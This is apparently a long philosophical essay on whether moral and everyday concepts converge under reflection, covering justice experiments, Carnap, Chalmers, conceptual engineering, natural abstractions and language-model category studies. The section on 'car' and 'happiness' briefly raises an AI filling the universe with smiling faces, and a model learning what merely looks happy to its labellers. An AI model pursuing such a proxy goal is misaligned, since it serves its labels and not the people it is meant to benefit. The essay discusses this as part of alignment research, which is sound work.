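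Half of the participants also had to wait 15 seconds and were told to consider other versions of the story and arguments on both sides. They took about twice as long over the stories, and fewer of them rated the two actions equally (39%, compared with 54% of the others). But the order in which they read the stories affected their judgments just as much as it affected the others'.

The wording of a choice had a similar effect. In one story, a disease was expected to kill 800 people, and participants chose between a programme that would certainly save 200 and one with a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Across this and a similar story about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of people saved, and 79% did when they were worded in terms of deaths.

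A defender of wide reflective equilibrium can reply that the method also draws on psychology, so people who learn about these effects can correct for them. People can certainly become more cautious, but they can't tell which rating is distorted just from learning that the average is 3.2 in one order and 4.2 in the other. The effects may also be temporary. If so, they are a bigger problem for surveys of people's judgments than for the claim that people would eventually agree.

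### Choosing before knowing one's place

The best evidence that people come to agree is from groups that talked. In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) asked groups of students in Canada, the United States and Poland to choose a principle for distributing income. Rawls had argued that fair principles are those people would choose without knowing their own place in society. To imitate this, they usually assigned each student to an income class at random after the group had chosen, and paid the student accordingly.

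The students began with four principles, though they could propose others:

- make the lowest income as high as possible, which was close to Rawls's own answer;
- make the average income as high as possible, which the economist John Harsanyi expected people to choose;
- make the average as high as possible after guaranteeing everyone a minimum, or floor;
- make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between the richest and the poorest.

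Discussions averaged about 25 minutes and ended with secret ballots. In most experiments the choice had to be unanimous, and a group that failed to agree received a distribution picked at random. Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, 78% chose the average with a floor, ten chose the highest average, and one chose Rawls's principle.

Students moved towards the winning principle while they talked. Just before the discussion, 236 of 409 ranked the floor principle first, and after the decision 287 did. They also became more confident in their rankings. In other groups, the researchers imposed the floor principle without discussion, and the number who ranked it first stayed at 25 of 50. This comparison group is small, but it suggests that discussing and deciding, not just the passage of time, changed people's minds.

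However, 57% of the students had already preferred the floor principle when they first read the list, so the groups started closer to agreement than Putnam and Nozick did. Many students also compromised. Of the 76 groups that reached a unanimous decision, only 20 had every member privately preferring the principle that the group chose.

The winning principle also had a blank in it, because each group had to decide how high the floor should be. A practice problem that the students worked through shows how much this matters. It offered four distributions, each with five income classes. If the classes are equally large, the figures are:

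| Distribution | Lowest income | Highest income | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $32,000 | $21,600 |
| 2 | $13,000 | $28,000 | $20,000 |
| 3 | $14,000 | $31,000 | $21,200 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $21,000 | $18,200 |

People who all accept the floor principle can still disagree about which of these societies is just, because they can set different floors. A floor of $12,000 selects distribution 1, which is also Harsanyi's choice. A floor of $14,000 selects distribution 3, and a floor of $15,000 selects distribution 4, which is Rawls's choice. The groups' floors did differ, with averages between about $10,300 and $11,300 in the three North American locations and an average of $19,700 among the nine Polish groups that set a floor. In one discussion, a student thought that a civilised society should be able to support at least 10% of its people, and another suggested 2%.

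Frohlich and Oppenheimer think their results have ethical weight because the students had to reason impartially. Nozick would probably object that people who choose a pattern of incomes before anyone has earned anything have already set aside what justice depends on. The experiment shows that people can agree on a rule under these conditions. To agree about justice, they would also have to agree that these are the right conditions for finding out what is just.

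Evidence can also increase disagreement. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 students, half of them for the death penalty and half against it, the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each side found the study that supported its own view more convincing, and afterwards reported holding that view more strongly. Later experiments have often failed to find this polarisation. The students' disagreement was also partly about a question of fact, whether executions deter murder, so the result is weaker evidence of whether they shared a concept of justice.

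### Who designs the reflection?

Frohlich and Oppenheimer had to decide which principles to put on the list, what to explain about them and when the students should vote. Anyone who asks what people would think after ideal reflection has to make similar decisions. In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealised version of them would value. These versions could differ in many ways. One might read every book on ethics, another might live for a thousand years, and a third might have a much larger brain. They might also disagree. The person could ask an idealised self which version to trust, but would first have to decide which idealised self to ask. Carlsmith thinks that imagining such selves can still be useful, but that people must at some point decide for themselves.

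Lukas Gloor, in *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* (2022), points out that people who plan their own reflection have to decide whom to talk to, which experiences to seek, when to stop, and how far to let arguments change them. Some people would welcome a complete change of values, while others would want to protect commitments they already have. Gloor regards these decisions as judgment calls, so two people who make them differently may end up with different values without either having made a mistake.

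A comment in the online discussion *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"* suggests that a person's conclusions might also depend on the order in which they consider the arguments, or that they might keep changing positions as they return to old ones.

The stability test can include the course a person's reflection takes by adding a variable r, so that a verdict becomes v(i, x, K, r). A defender of the weak reading could require everyone to follow the same r. That makes agreement easier, but a different r might have led everyone to agree on a different verdict. If people may choose their own r, agreement would be much better evidence that they share a concept, but harder to reach.

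The course of reflection doesn't always affect its conclusion. Mathematicians can learn about prime numbers in any order and still agree that Mersenne's number isn't prime, because they can all multiply its two factors. People who disagree about the runaway trolley have no comparable check, so an early decision is more likely to affect what they conclude.

None of these studies followed people with opposed views through months of argument. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers had years of training, but the researchers tested them only once, and Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students usually talked for less than an hour. A better experiment would divide people with different views into several separate groups, give every group the same facts and arguments in a different order, and let them argue for a long time. People would have to agree across groups as well as within them, because members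 of the same group would have influenced one another. No experiment seems to have tested whether they would.

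## Does it matter if a concept fails, and can it be repaired?

Nobody knows whether people who argued for long enough would agree about justice, but perhaps they can manage without full agreement. The online essay *Fuzzy Boundaries, Real Concepts* defends everyday moral concepts, such as honesty and consent, on roughly these grounds. In the essay, a character called Chris notices that any cutoff for how thoroughly a planet must dominate its orbit would be arbitrary, and concludes that he is as much a planet as Mars is. He is wrong because an unclear boundary leaves only some cases undecided, and a person is clearly not a planet.

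The essay proposes that people are dishonest when they communicate in a way intended to give someone false beliefs. It rejects defining honesty as saying only what one can affirm as true, because that would make jokes dishonest and would count someone who misled people with carefully chosen truths as honest. Under the proposed definition, an applicant who lists only successes on a CV is honest, because employers expect this, but a witness who does the same under subpoena is not. Some cases remain hard, such as when the audience will misunderstand whatever the speaker says, but they don't make it any less clear that misdirecting a friend to spare them a painful fact is dishonest. Similarly, it can be hard to respect a preference that someone has not stated, but it is easy to see what is wrong with hugging a person who has asked not to be hugged.

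This defence works when unclear cases are rare and little depends on them. The harm from an unclear boundary is roughly the share of cases that fall near it multiplied by the harm of disagreeing about one of them. Both are usually small for honesty between friends. Unclear cases of "mother" were also rare in 1990, because few women had carried a child from another woman's egg, but who would raise the Calverts' child depended on where the boundary was drawn.

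The share of unclear cases can also grow, because people who gain from them will look for them. Suppose we defined honesty as saying nothing false, and this rule gave the right verdict on 98% of ordinary statements. A salesman who wanted to mislead his customers without breaking the rule would choose nearly all his statements from the other 2%. A definition that works well in ordinary use can therefore work badly when people try to get around it.

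The defence is also weak for "justice", because dividing 13 coins between two workers is an ordinary case and people disagree about how to do it. A commenter on the essay added that usefulness is a low bar, since a definition that suits one person's purposes may not suit another's. The essay recommends editing most common concepts about human interaction instead of discarding them, but this leaves open how to edit them and who decides whether the result is better.

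### Carnap's replacements

In the 1940s the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a method he called explication, which replaces an unclear concept with a more exact one. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, illustrates its four criteria with Carnap's example of replacing "warmer", as a matter of how things feel, with temperature:

- *Similarity.* People can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one. What feels warmer usually has a higher temperature.
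- *Exactness.* The new concept has explicit rules of use, which for temperature refer to thermometers.
- *Fruitfulness.* It helps people to state general laws, such as the law relating a gas's temperature to its pressure and volume.
- *Simplicity.* Its rules, and the laws that use it, are simple.

The two concepts can be similar without applying to exactly the same things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap thought that the everyday concept of a fish originally applied to whales, but that biologists were right to exclude them because the narrower concept was more useful for research. So he would have accepted that biologists changed the concept.

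One of Carnap's own explications concerns what scientists mean when they say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H. He distinguished two ideas. In the first, the evidence leaves the hypothesis probable, above some threshold t. In the second, the evidence makes it more probable than it was before:

P(H given E) > t

P(H given E) > P(H).

If the threshold is 90%, evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability from 5% to 30% confirms it only in the second sense. Evidence that lowers the probability from 99% to 95% confirms it only in the first.

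Carnap's distinction between two senses of confirmation resolves a paradox that Carl Hempel found in 1945. It seems that evidence for a claim is also evidence for whatever the claim implies, and that a claim gains support when something it implies turns out to be true. For any two unrelated statements A and B, the combined claim "A and B" implies A, so A confirms "A and B". But "A and B" also implies B, so A confirms B. Every statement would then confirm every other. The mistake is to combine the two principles, because the first holds for confirmation in the first sense and the second for confirmation in the second. The two senses are easy to confuse, and Carnap later admitted that he had done so in parts of his book's first edition.

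The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication cannot solve typical philosophical problems about everyday concepts. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. He wrote that to offer such a person a scientific concept is "to change the subject". His objection resembles the earlier complaint against "g-mother".

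Pinder thinks philosophers have usually made Strawson's objection sound cruder than it was. Strawson argued that people use everyday concepts for many purposes, such as describing how things feel or pleading in court, and that a concept designed for science can't serve all of them. For example, a bath may feel warm to one person and cold to another. Someone who is puzzled about whether it is really warm, really cold or neither will still be puzzled after reading a thermometer. Strawson also thought a solution to such a puzzle should explain how it arose.

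Carnap replied that many traditional problems arise only because everyday language is imprecise, so nothing is lost if they disappear when people speak more exactly. His treatment of confirmation supports this reply and meets Strawson's own standard, since it explains why each principle looked right and why the two together led to absurdity. The reply is less convincing about the bath, and even less so about justice, where the disagreement doesn't seem to come from careless wording.

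Explication also doesn't guarantee that people will reach the same concept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap held that no replacement is uniquely correct and that several can coexist for different purposes. Someone who cares most about fruitfulness will accept larger departures from the old concept than someone who cares most about similarity. Stern and Brown could both claim to have explicated "planet" by Carnap's criteria.

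### Banning the word

When two people define a word differently, it helps to know whether they disagree about anything else. William James tells of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if this means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel always faces him. Once people have made this distinction, they have nothing left to argue about.

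Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, offers a test that works even when nobody can define the disputed word:

1. Ban the word, along with its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that the two sides still disagree about, and whose disagreement is part of the original one.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not merely about the word. If there isn't, it probably was.

If two people disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer, they can give up the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he stabbed the victim. Now suppose Stern and Brown, who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet, give up the word "planet". They agree about Pluto's mass, its shape and what shares its orbit. They might still disagree about whether astronomers should respect tradition or use terms in whatever way best serves science. But these questions bear on Pluto only through what "planet"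 should mean, so Chalmers doesn't count them as part of a dispute about Pluto itself. He concludes that the dispute is verbal. It can still be worth having, because the choice of a word affects which questions people find natural to ask.

The result depends on who is arguing. Suppose one person defines free will as the ability to do what one wants, and another defines it as the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. They can call these "freedom-1" and "freedom-2" and see whether they still disagree. One pair of philosophers might still disagree about whether people need freedom-2 to deserve blame. Another pair might agree about blame, punishment and everything else, and discover that they had been arguing only about which ability to call "free will".

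The test runs into difficulty with "ought". Suppose a follower of Kant thinks an act is right if it respects certain duties, and a consequentialist thinks it is right if it has the best consequences. They ban "right" and speak of "right-1" and "right-2" instead. They still disagree, because one thinks people ought to do what is right-1 and the other thinks they ought to do what is right-2. But "ought" is nearly a synonym of "right", so they ban "ought" too. Once they have banned every moral word, they may agree on every sentence they can still form, including those about the act's motives and effects.

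According to the third step, this would make their dispute merely verbal. Chalmers thinks they still disagree about what to do, but have run out of words to express the disagreement because "ought" is so basic. He calls such concepts bedrock concepts. His other candidates include consciousness and existence. Two people could agree about everything a mouse does and everything in its brain, but still disagree about whether it is conscious. "Car" is not a bedrock concept, because people who agreed about an object's wheels, engine and use could have only a verbal dispute about whether it was a car.

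In both a verbal dispute and a dispute over a bedrock concept, the parties can't state their disagreement without the disputed term, so the test alone can't distinguish the two. Chalmers admits that he has no foolproof way to do so. One sign of a bedrock concept is that it resists analysis but often appears in analyses of other concepts. Moore's open question argument may also help to show that "ought" expresses a bedrock concept. A critic can reply that concepts form a web with no bottom layer, in which "ought" helps to explain "murder" and "murder" helps to explain "ought". Some moral subjectivists also think that when people agree on all the non-moral facts, any remaining moral dispute is only a verbal one about whose preferences are at issue.

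Putnam and Nozick's disagreement fits Chalmers's account fairly well, because if they had given up the word "justice", they would still have disagreed about what governments ought to pay for. Chalmers also thinks people can share a bedrock concept while disagreeing enormously about what falls under it. If he is right, "ought" may fail the stability test badly even though everyone means the same thing by it.

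### Redefining for a purpose

Critical people test the beliefs they grew up with and drop the ones that fail. In *Philosophy as the Study of Defective Concepts*, Scharp says he thinks they should treat their concepts the same way. He calls this "conceptual engineering", a phrase he took from the philosopher Simon Blackburn's introductory book *Think*.

Sally Haslanger begins by asking what people need a concept for. Her best-known example is "woman", which seems to mean an adult human female. As Scharp describes her proposal, people should use the word for those who are subordinated because of stereotypically female characteristics. This would make the subordination explicit, and opponents of injustice could then aim for a world with no women in this sense, where nobody is subordinated for that reason.

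The proposal does poorly on Carnap's criterion of similarity. A powerful queen who escaped subordination would not be a woman under the new definition, though nearly everyone would call her one. Haslanger could answer that the definition is meant to serve justice rather than match existing usage. But she reports that the philosopher Jennifer Saul also doubts that Haslanger's definitions are politically useful.

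It is unclear whether Haslanger's proposal about the word "woman" changes the subject. Scharp distinguishes three readings. Haslanger may want people to alter the concept they have, or to attach the word to a different concept. Or she may think the word already refers to a subordinate social position, because of its role in society, although speakers don't realise this. On this third reading, "woman" is like "water" in 1750, which referred to H2O before anyone knew it did, and the proposal corrects people's beliefs without changing what the word refers to. Scharp prefers the second reading.

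Scharp's own project begins with a concept that he thinks is inconsistent. People normally accept two rules about truth, here applied to snow:

- If "snow is white" is true, then snow is white.
- If snow is white, then "snow is white" is true.

Let L be the sentence "L is not true". If L is true, then by the first rule L is not true. So L can't be true. But then, by the second rule, "L is not true" is true, and that sentence is L, so L is true. Scharp concludes that the reasoning contains no mistake and that the concept of truth itself is defective.

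Scharp proposes to replace the concept of truth with two concepts. Descending truth obeys only the first rule, and ascending truth only the second. Let D be the sentence "D is not descending true". If D were descending true, the first rule would imply that it isn't, so D is not descending true. Deriving a contradiction from this would require the second rule, which descending truth doesn't obey. Scharp wants linguists and philosophers to use the two new concepts when they explain the meanings of sentences. He thinks everyone else can keep the old one, since people rarely meet a sentence like L. He agrees with the defenders of fuzzy concepts that a defect can be harmless in ordinary use.

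Scharp thinks most concepts philosophers discuss, including goodness and justice, are inconsistent. For truth, he can point to a contradiction that anyone can derive in a few lines. It is harder to find one in "justice". Putnam and Nozick, for example, disagreed about justice without either having to contradict himself.

### Should people give up "democracy"?

Proposals like these assume that people can change what their words mean. *How Not to Change the Subject* (Haslanger 2020) cites the philosopher Herman Cappelen's view that conceptual engineering is impossible, or possible only in a very restricted sense. Scharp reports that Cappelen argues people have little or no control over the concepts they use. If Putnam was right about "water", this lack of control is easy to understand, because announcing a definition doesn't change the samples and experts that a word's meaning depends on.

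The vote on Pluto suggests that people have some control over what a word means, at least where they accept an authority. The IAU changed what "planet" means in official astronomy. But it couldn't stop scientists like Stern and Zurlo from using the word in the old way, and no organisation has even that much authority over what "justice" means.

In 2023 Cappelen recommended the more drastic remedy of no longer using the words "democracy" and "democratic". *On What Matters in Assessing Concepts* (Kazankov 2025) summarises his reasons: the words probably have no settled meaning, they lead to pointless verbal disputes, demagogues exploit them, and people can say what they want to say more effectively in other terms.

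Cappelen grants that people agree about some cases. They call Norway and Canada democracies, but not North Korea or the car company Tesla. The difference presumably lies in how these bodies make decisions. But judges, central banks and private companies make many important decisions in Canada without asking the public. Cappelen doubts that anything about the way people use the word settles which kinds of decision have to be democratic, how many of them do, what the acceptable procedures have in common, or what sort of society must surround them. Political theorists disagree too, so deferring to experts doesn't help.

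Kazankov replies that the meaning is partly settled, because people broadly agree that a system is more democratic, other things being equal, the more it lets the people influence decisions through fair processes. He finds this idea in dictionaries and in the work of several political theorists. Joseph Schumpeter counted even systems with unfair electoral competition as democracies, but Kazankov answers that Schumpeter was only setting a minimum and could still agree that fairer elections make a country more democratic. As evidence that the public also connects democracy with fairness, Kazankov notes that governments that rig elections usually pretend the elections were fair, which they would have little reason to do if nobody made that connection. He accepts that a full answer would require surveys.

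He also applies Chalmers's test. If people stopped saying "democracy", they would still disagree about what makes a decision procedure fair, for example about how far a majority may go against the interests of a minority. Many disputes about democracy are therefore not merely verbal.

This is a good answer to the claim that the word is meaningless, but it doesn't make the concept stable. People who accept the formula can still disagree about what counts as "fair", just as people who share Rawls's concept of justice can disagree about what counts as "proper". Kazankov accepts that his formula doesn't settle how fair a system must be to count as a democracy. He argues that a partly settled word can still be useful because it leads people to consider elections, courts and a free press together, and to recognise attacks on all three as parts of one process.

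He also thinks abandoning the word could backfire. Demagogues might go on using "democracy" with nobody left to challenge them, or they might exploit "people's rule" instead. He would rather teach people that a democratic decision can be a bad one, just as a parent who spoils two children equally treats them fairly but still shouldn't spoil them. Neither philosopher has much evidence about what happens when a community deliberately drops an important political word, so the practical side of their disagreement remains open.

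### Repairing "ought"

Whether people should keep a concept may depend on what it does for them. *The Ethics of Conceptualization* (Queloz, 2025) argues that people can make true, well-supported judgments and still deserve criticism for the concepts they use. For instance, someone who has the concept of blasphemy may correctly judge that a joke is blasphemous and treat this as a reason not to tell it, while someone who rejects the concept can accept every fact about the joke and see no such reason. Asking whether people should think in terms of blasphemy therefore means asking for what Queloz calls "reasons for reasons". He proposes judging concepts by the needs they serve, as well as by how well they match the structure of the world.

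This seems a sensible standard for many concepts. Astronomers need to explain how solar systems are arranged, so they can ask which concept of a planet best helps them do that. For a moral concept, though, people also have to decide which needs should count. A priest may need the concept of blasphemy to protect what he holds sacred, while a comedian may need to be free of it. People can't decide between these needs without relying on other moral concepts.

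Scharp has a related worry about changing concepts for the wrong kind of reason. He imagines someone who thinks abortion is permissible and infanticide is not. This person finds that these views fit badly with their ideas about rights and about how things persist through time, so they consider adopting a different concept of time. The change would make their moral views easier to hold, but that isn't a reason to think the new concept is a good concept of time. Kazankov sees little hope of weighing a concept's accuracy against its moral effects on a single scale.

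The problem is most serious for "ought" itself, as Matti Eklund argued in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). Suppose people on Earth use "ought-1", a moral concept based on happiness, and people on Moral Twin Earth use "ought-2", which is based on what everyone could will that everyone do. Which concept people should use depends on what "should" means. If it means ought-1, the answer is whichever concept would make people happier. If it means ought-2, the answer is whichever one everyone could will that everyone use. These answers may differ, and choosing between the two standards requires a further "should".

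The standard set by one concept can favor using a different one. If people who used ought-2 kept their promises more often and were happier as a result, then by the standard of ought-1 they ought to go on using ought-2. But this would give no reason to a person who didn't already accept ought-1. The committee that redefined the kilogram had an easier task, because its members wanted measurements to stay steady and could pursue that aim without first agreeing on what a kilogram is.

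If "ought" is a bedrock concept that both communities share, there may be a right answer about which standard they should follow. But they can't reach it by defining their terms more carefully, because they have no terms more basic than "ought".

People can still repair less basic moral concepts, because they can judge one by the standard of another. According to *Fuzzy Boundaries, Real Concepts*, the older norm about unwanted touching protected only people of equal or higher status than the person doing the touching, while the newer norm protects everyone. Those who made the change didn't need a theory of what "ought" means, because they already believed that people of lower status mattered equally. Someone who didn't share that belief would have seen the new norm as a different rule rather than an improvement on the old one.

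## Would other minds arrive at the same concepts?

People who agree about a concept usually share a language, an upbringing and a species, and any of these could explain their agreement. A better test is whether a mind with different senses and needs would form the concept without learning it from people. If several such minds did, something in the world would probably explain why the concept is stable.

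*Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?* compares concepts to crabs, which evolved from several separate lineages. Once biologists knew this, they could easily understand the differences between crabs, but were puzzled by how alike they looked. Similarly, if each person builds concepts in their own head, it is unsurprising that people disagree, and we need to explain why they agree.

Babies can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. A one-megabyte image has 8 million bits, so there are 2^(8,000,000) possible images, and a rule for "apple" has to give an answer for each. A learner with no preference among rules would need about that many labelled examples to find the right one. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, the researcher John Wentworth concludes that babies must already have some idea of what sort of thing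 a word can stand for. But all babies have human brains, so this doesn't show whether the idea comes from the world or from the brain.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth thinks it comes mostly from the world. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides this view into three claims:

- *Abstractability.* For most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away.
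- *Human compatibility.* These summaries are the concepts that people use every day.
- *Convergence.* Many different kinds of mind learn and use roughly the same summaries.

A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle. If balls bounce around a box without losing energy, tiny uncertainties about their positions soon grow until nobody can say where any ball is. An observer can still know the number of balls, their total energy and the size of the box. The hypothesis resembles the older idea of natural kinds, but it also predicts which concepts other minds will have.

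Wentworth allows for exceptions, in which people use a word with no natural abstraction behind it. He thinks the sign of this is constant confusion when they talk to each other. He doesn't count the old dispute over whether whales are fish as an example. In his view, "fish" and "mammal" are overlapping clusters, and a whale is at least on the edge of both. Comparing it with fish tells us more about its body shape, while comparing it with mammals tells us more about its genes.

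Putnam and Nozick understood each other well and still disagreed about justice, so looking for confusion would be a poor way to detect trouble with that concept. The essay on crabs suggests that people may have converged very little on "consciousness" and "human values". Wentworth said in 2022 that his framework could not yet handle mathematical concepts such as "group", which do best on the stability test.

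### Two batches of coin tosses

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one mind can be sure that its concepts will translate into another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about what they observe but may explain it differently. Each uses latents, which are quantities they infer rather than observe. Alice's latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

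- *Mediation.* Once she knows the latent, one part of the system tells her nothing more about another part.
- *Redundancy.* She can work out the latent from any one part alone.

Suppose the system is a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, though nobody knows this at first, and the parts are two batches of 1,000 tosses, X₁ and X₂. Someone who sees about 700 heads in the first batch will expect about 700 in the second. But someone who already knows the bias, Λ, learns nothing about the second batch from the first:

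P(X₁ and X₂ given Λ) = P(X₁ given Λ) × P(X₂ given Λ).

The bias therefore meets the first condition. It also comes close to meeting the second, because the typical error in estimating it from n tosses is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / n),

or about 0.014 for 1,000 tosses. Two people who saw different batches would both put the bias near 70%. For a single toss the formula gives 0.46, so if the parts were single tosses, nobody could recover the bias from one of them. The parts have to be large enough.

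Suppose Bob explains the tosses with a different latent that also makes the batches independent. If it did not determine the bias, the first batch would still help him predict the second, so the batches would not be independent. Bob's latent must therefore determine the bias, whatever else it contains. For instance, he might describe the coin's exact shape and how it is thrown, and Alice's number would follow from his description.

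This guarantee requires redundancy. Bob could use the complete record of the first batch as his latent, because once he has it, seeing that batch again adds nothing. He could then work out Alice's latent from his own only if the first batch alone gave him enough information to do so.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that the result survives small errors, and they calculate the size of the error in one example. They ask which side of a coin came up more often in one batch of 1,000 flips, when every bias is equally likely beforehand. Someone who has seen only the other batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the answer, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits, twice as much.

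This result about translation requires Alice and Bob to already make the same predictions and divide the world into the same parts, which a mind with different senses might not do. Some systems also have no natural latent. The theorem shows only that Bob could work out Alice's concept, not that he uses it. Wentworth and Lorell expect minds with limited capacity to favour natural latents because these are the smallest summaries that suffice, but they offer this as an intuition.

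Two minds can also share a latent variable and still classify things differently. For example, Alice and Bob can both know that a coin lands heads 51% of the time and disagree about whether to call it fair.

### From trees to friendship

The examples in the paper are a coin, a die, a gas, a picture of a bicycle and an abstract random process. Elsewhere Wentworth and Lorell often use dogs and trees. A sympathetic critic has complained that they seldom discuss friendship, loyalty or goodness, although much of the interest in the theory comes from the hope that machines could share such concepts.

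Friendship might turn out to be natural in this sense. Two people's messages and visits both show how close they are, and an observer who already knows how close they are may learn little more about the visits from the messages. An alien who wanted to predict human behaviour could use closeness as a summary.

It is less clear whether other minds would arrive at our concept of honesty. Someone who sets an ant trap deceives ants into carrying poison home as food, but few people would call that person dishonest. An army that lays an ambush also deceives, yet people object far more to luring an enemy with a white flag, because both sides need surrender to remain possible. Perhaps only minds that deal with each other on fairly equal terms would need a concept that separates these cases.

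Goodness is harder still, because it isn't clear which observations it would summarise. Two observers could predict everything the vineyard owner and his workers will do and still disagree about what he should pay them. The theorem assumes that observers agree about predictions, and these two already do.

*What Values May an AI Learn?* predicts that an alien would notice trees, but suggests that love and laughter would be harder to learn for a mind without the brain circuitry for them. It describes kindness and honour as relatively simple, but probably less natural than they seem to people. These are guesses, since nobody has met an alien mind. A mind that knew more than people do could also have concepts they lack, just as physics students today have the concept of voltage and people 500 years ago did not.

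### "Car" and "happiness"

In the 2000s the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building AI systems that would value human happiness. Yudkowsky objected that such a system might fill the universe with tiny smiling faces. In a later online exchange about their dispute, one participant accepted that an AI would learn a robust concept of a car, but doubted that the language models of the time could learn one of happiness or goodness, in large part because people have no robust concept of these themselves. The participant also argued that a system trained on people's labels predicts them best if it learns their mistakes too, so it might learn what looks happy to the labellers.

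The other participant replied that people can predict what others want without defining it, by imagining themselves in their place. A neural network might likewise learn a reasonable approximation of what people want, even if nobody can write down a definition.

The reply is convincing about prediction. A good enough system could learn that one biographer would call Wittgenstein happy and another would not. But it would then know how people disagree and still have no verdict of its own. The problem hardly arises for "car", because people label nearly all cars the same way. Language models have improved greatly since the exchange, and better models can predict what people will say with fewer errors, but they can't find a single human verdict when people disagree.

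### Energy before and after relativity

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong asks how to extend a concept when the features it relied on break down. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he calls the breakdown "model splintering" and the repair "concept extrapolation". One of his examples is energy, which physicists had to rethink after relativity. For Newton's followers, a body of mass m moving at speed v had kinetic energy ½mv². In relativity it has

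mc² × (1 / √(1 − v²/c²) − 1).

As with mass, the difference is negligible at everyday speeds, but at 60% of the speed of light the first formula gives 0.18mc² and the second gives 0.25mc². Armstrong thinks the old and new concepts are clearly continuous, though not exactly the same, and that the old one had only one real successor.

Other concepts have several possible extrapolations. According to Armstrong, the old idea of hot and cold led both to the concept of temperature in physics and to the study of how heat feels. He warns that physics may make extrapolation look easier than it is, perhaps because physicists have discarded the alternatives.

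Armstrong's test case for machines has the same structure as the "mother" example. A system learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". It is then shown an unsmiling face labelled "happy". Armstrong wants the system to detect that the expression and the label no longer match, and to produce several candidates for what its goal could mean instead of silently keeping one.

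Which candidates are useful depends on the cases seen. In another test, each picture shows two zeros or two ones, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve in either digit would sort the pictures equally well. The system needs further pictures, such as a zero above a one, to learn which features can vary separately. A list of candidates can therefore be complete for the cases seen so far and still miss a distinction that a later case requires, which is Waismann's point about cats.

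Armstrong also sees a fairly straight line from the declaration that "all men are created equal" to votes for women, although he admits that this contradicts what its writers wrote and intended. The line looks straight partly because the campaigners for women's suffrage won. Their opponents could have claimed to be extending the same sentence by keeping to the word "men". Armstrong doesn't think there is a true essence of human values that would make one extension correct. His method, like coherent extrapolated volition, relies on choices about how to extend values, and he thinks that mostly experiments will show whether it works.

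### Machines that learned from people

Language models are the nearest thing to other minds that researchers can test on human categories. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 models with classic data from Rosch and from McCloskey and Glucksberg, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. For each model, they grouped words with similar embeddings, the lists of numbers the model uses to represent words, and compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. They did much worse at matching people's ratings of how typical each item is of its category, with correlations below 0.2 for most models.

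These results are already dated. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, and the researchers could not test closed systems such as GPT-5 and Claude because the method needs access to a model's internals. The most useful evidence for judging convergence may come from the oldest kind of model tested. Word2Vec and GloVe, which learn only from which words appear near each other, matched the human categories about as well as much newer models. So a program can recover many human categories from patterns in human text, without any experience of furniture or fruit.

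Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, asked whether models also reproduce the differences between people. They gave ten small models the questions about animals and politicians that Marti and colleagues had used. To imitate 1,800 people, they told the models to answer as someone of a certain race, gender, age, home town and occupation. The estimated probability that real people held more than one concept for a word was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. No model came close to human diversity. Models with alignment training, which steers a model towards preferred answers, were generally less diverse than comparable models without it.

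Two papers from 2026 repeat the finding about alignment, but they summarise earlier experiments, so they don't show how the newest models would do. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) adds that there is no reliable way to restore diversity, because making a model's output more random makes it incoherent faster than it makes it original. Agreement among a thousand simulated people is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to a thousand independent ones.

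*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an effect in the other direction, from models to people. Writers who get ideas from a language model produce stories that are more similar to one another, and people pick up the models' vocabulary. If this extends to concepts, people surveyed about a word could agree more only because they had consulted the same few models.

### Would a separate start lead to the same place?

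Wentworth and Lorell cite signs that neural networks form concepts people can recognise, and that different networks form similar ones. But people wrote the text and took the photographs that these networks learned from. Suppose that a model trained on human text would pick up a concept with probability 95% if the world holds the concept in place, and 90% if only human habit does. Finding the concept in the model then multiplies the odds in favour of the world by

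0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06,

which is almost no evidence. For a mind that had never encountered people, the probabilities might be 80% and 10%, and the same discovery would multiply the odds by 8. The numbers are invented, but the difference doesn't depend on their exact values.

A better experiment would let a system learn from raw observations. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) proposes a theory of how this could work, in which each new piece of experience goes to the concept that allows the shortest description of it. As experience accumulates, concepts grow, shrink, split and merge, as "planet" did. But the shortest description presumably depends on what the system has observed. A system that had mostly recorded orbits might group the planets as Brown does, while one that had mostly recorded surfaces might group them as Stern does.

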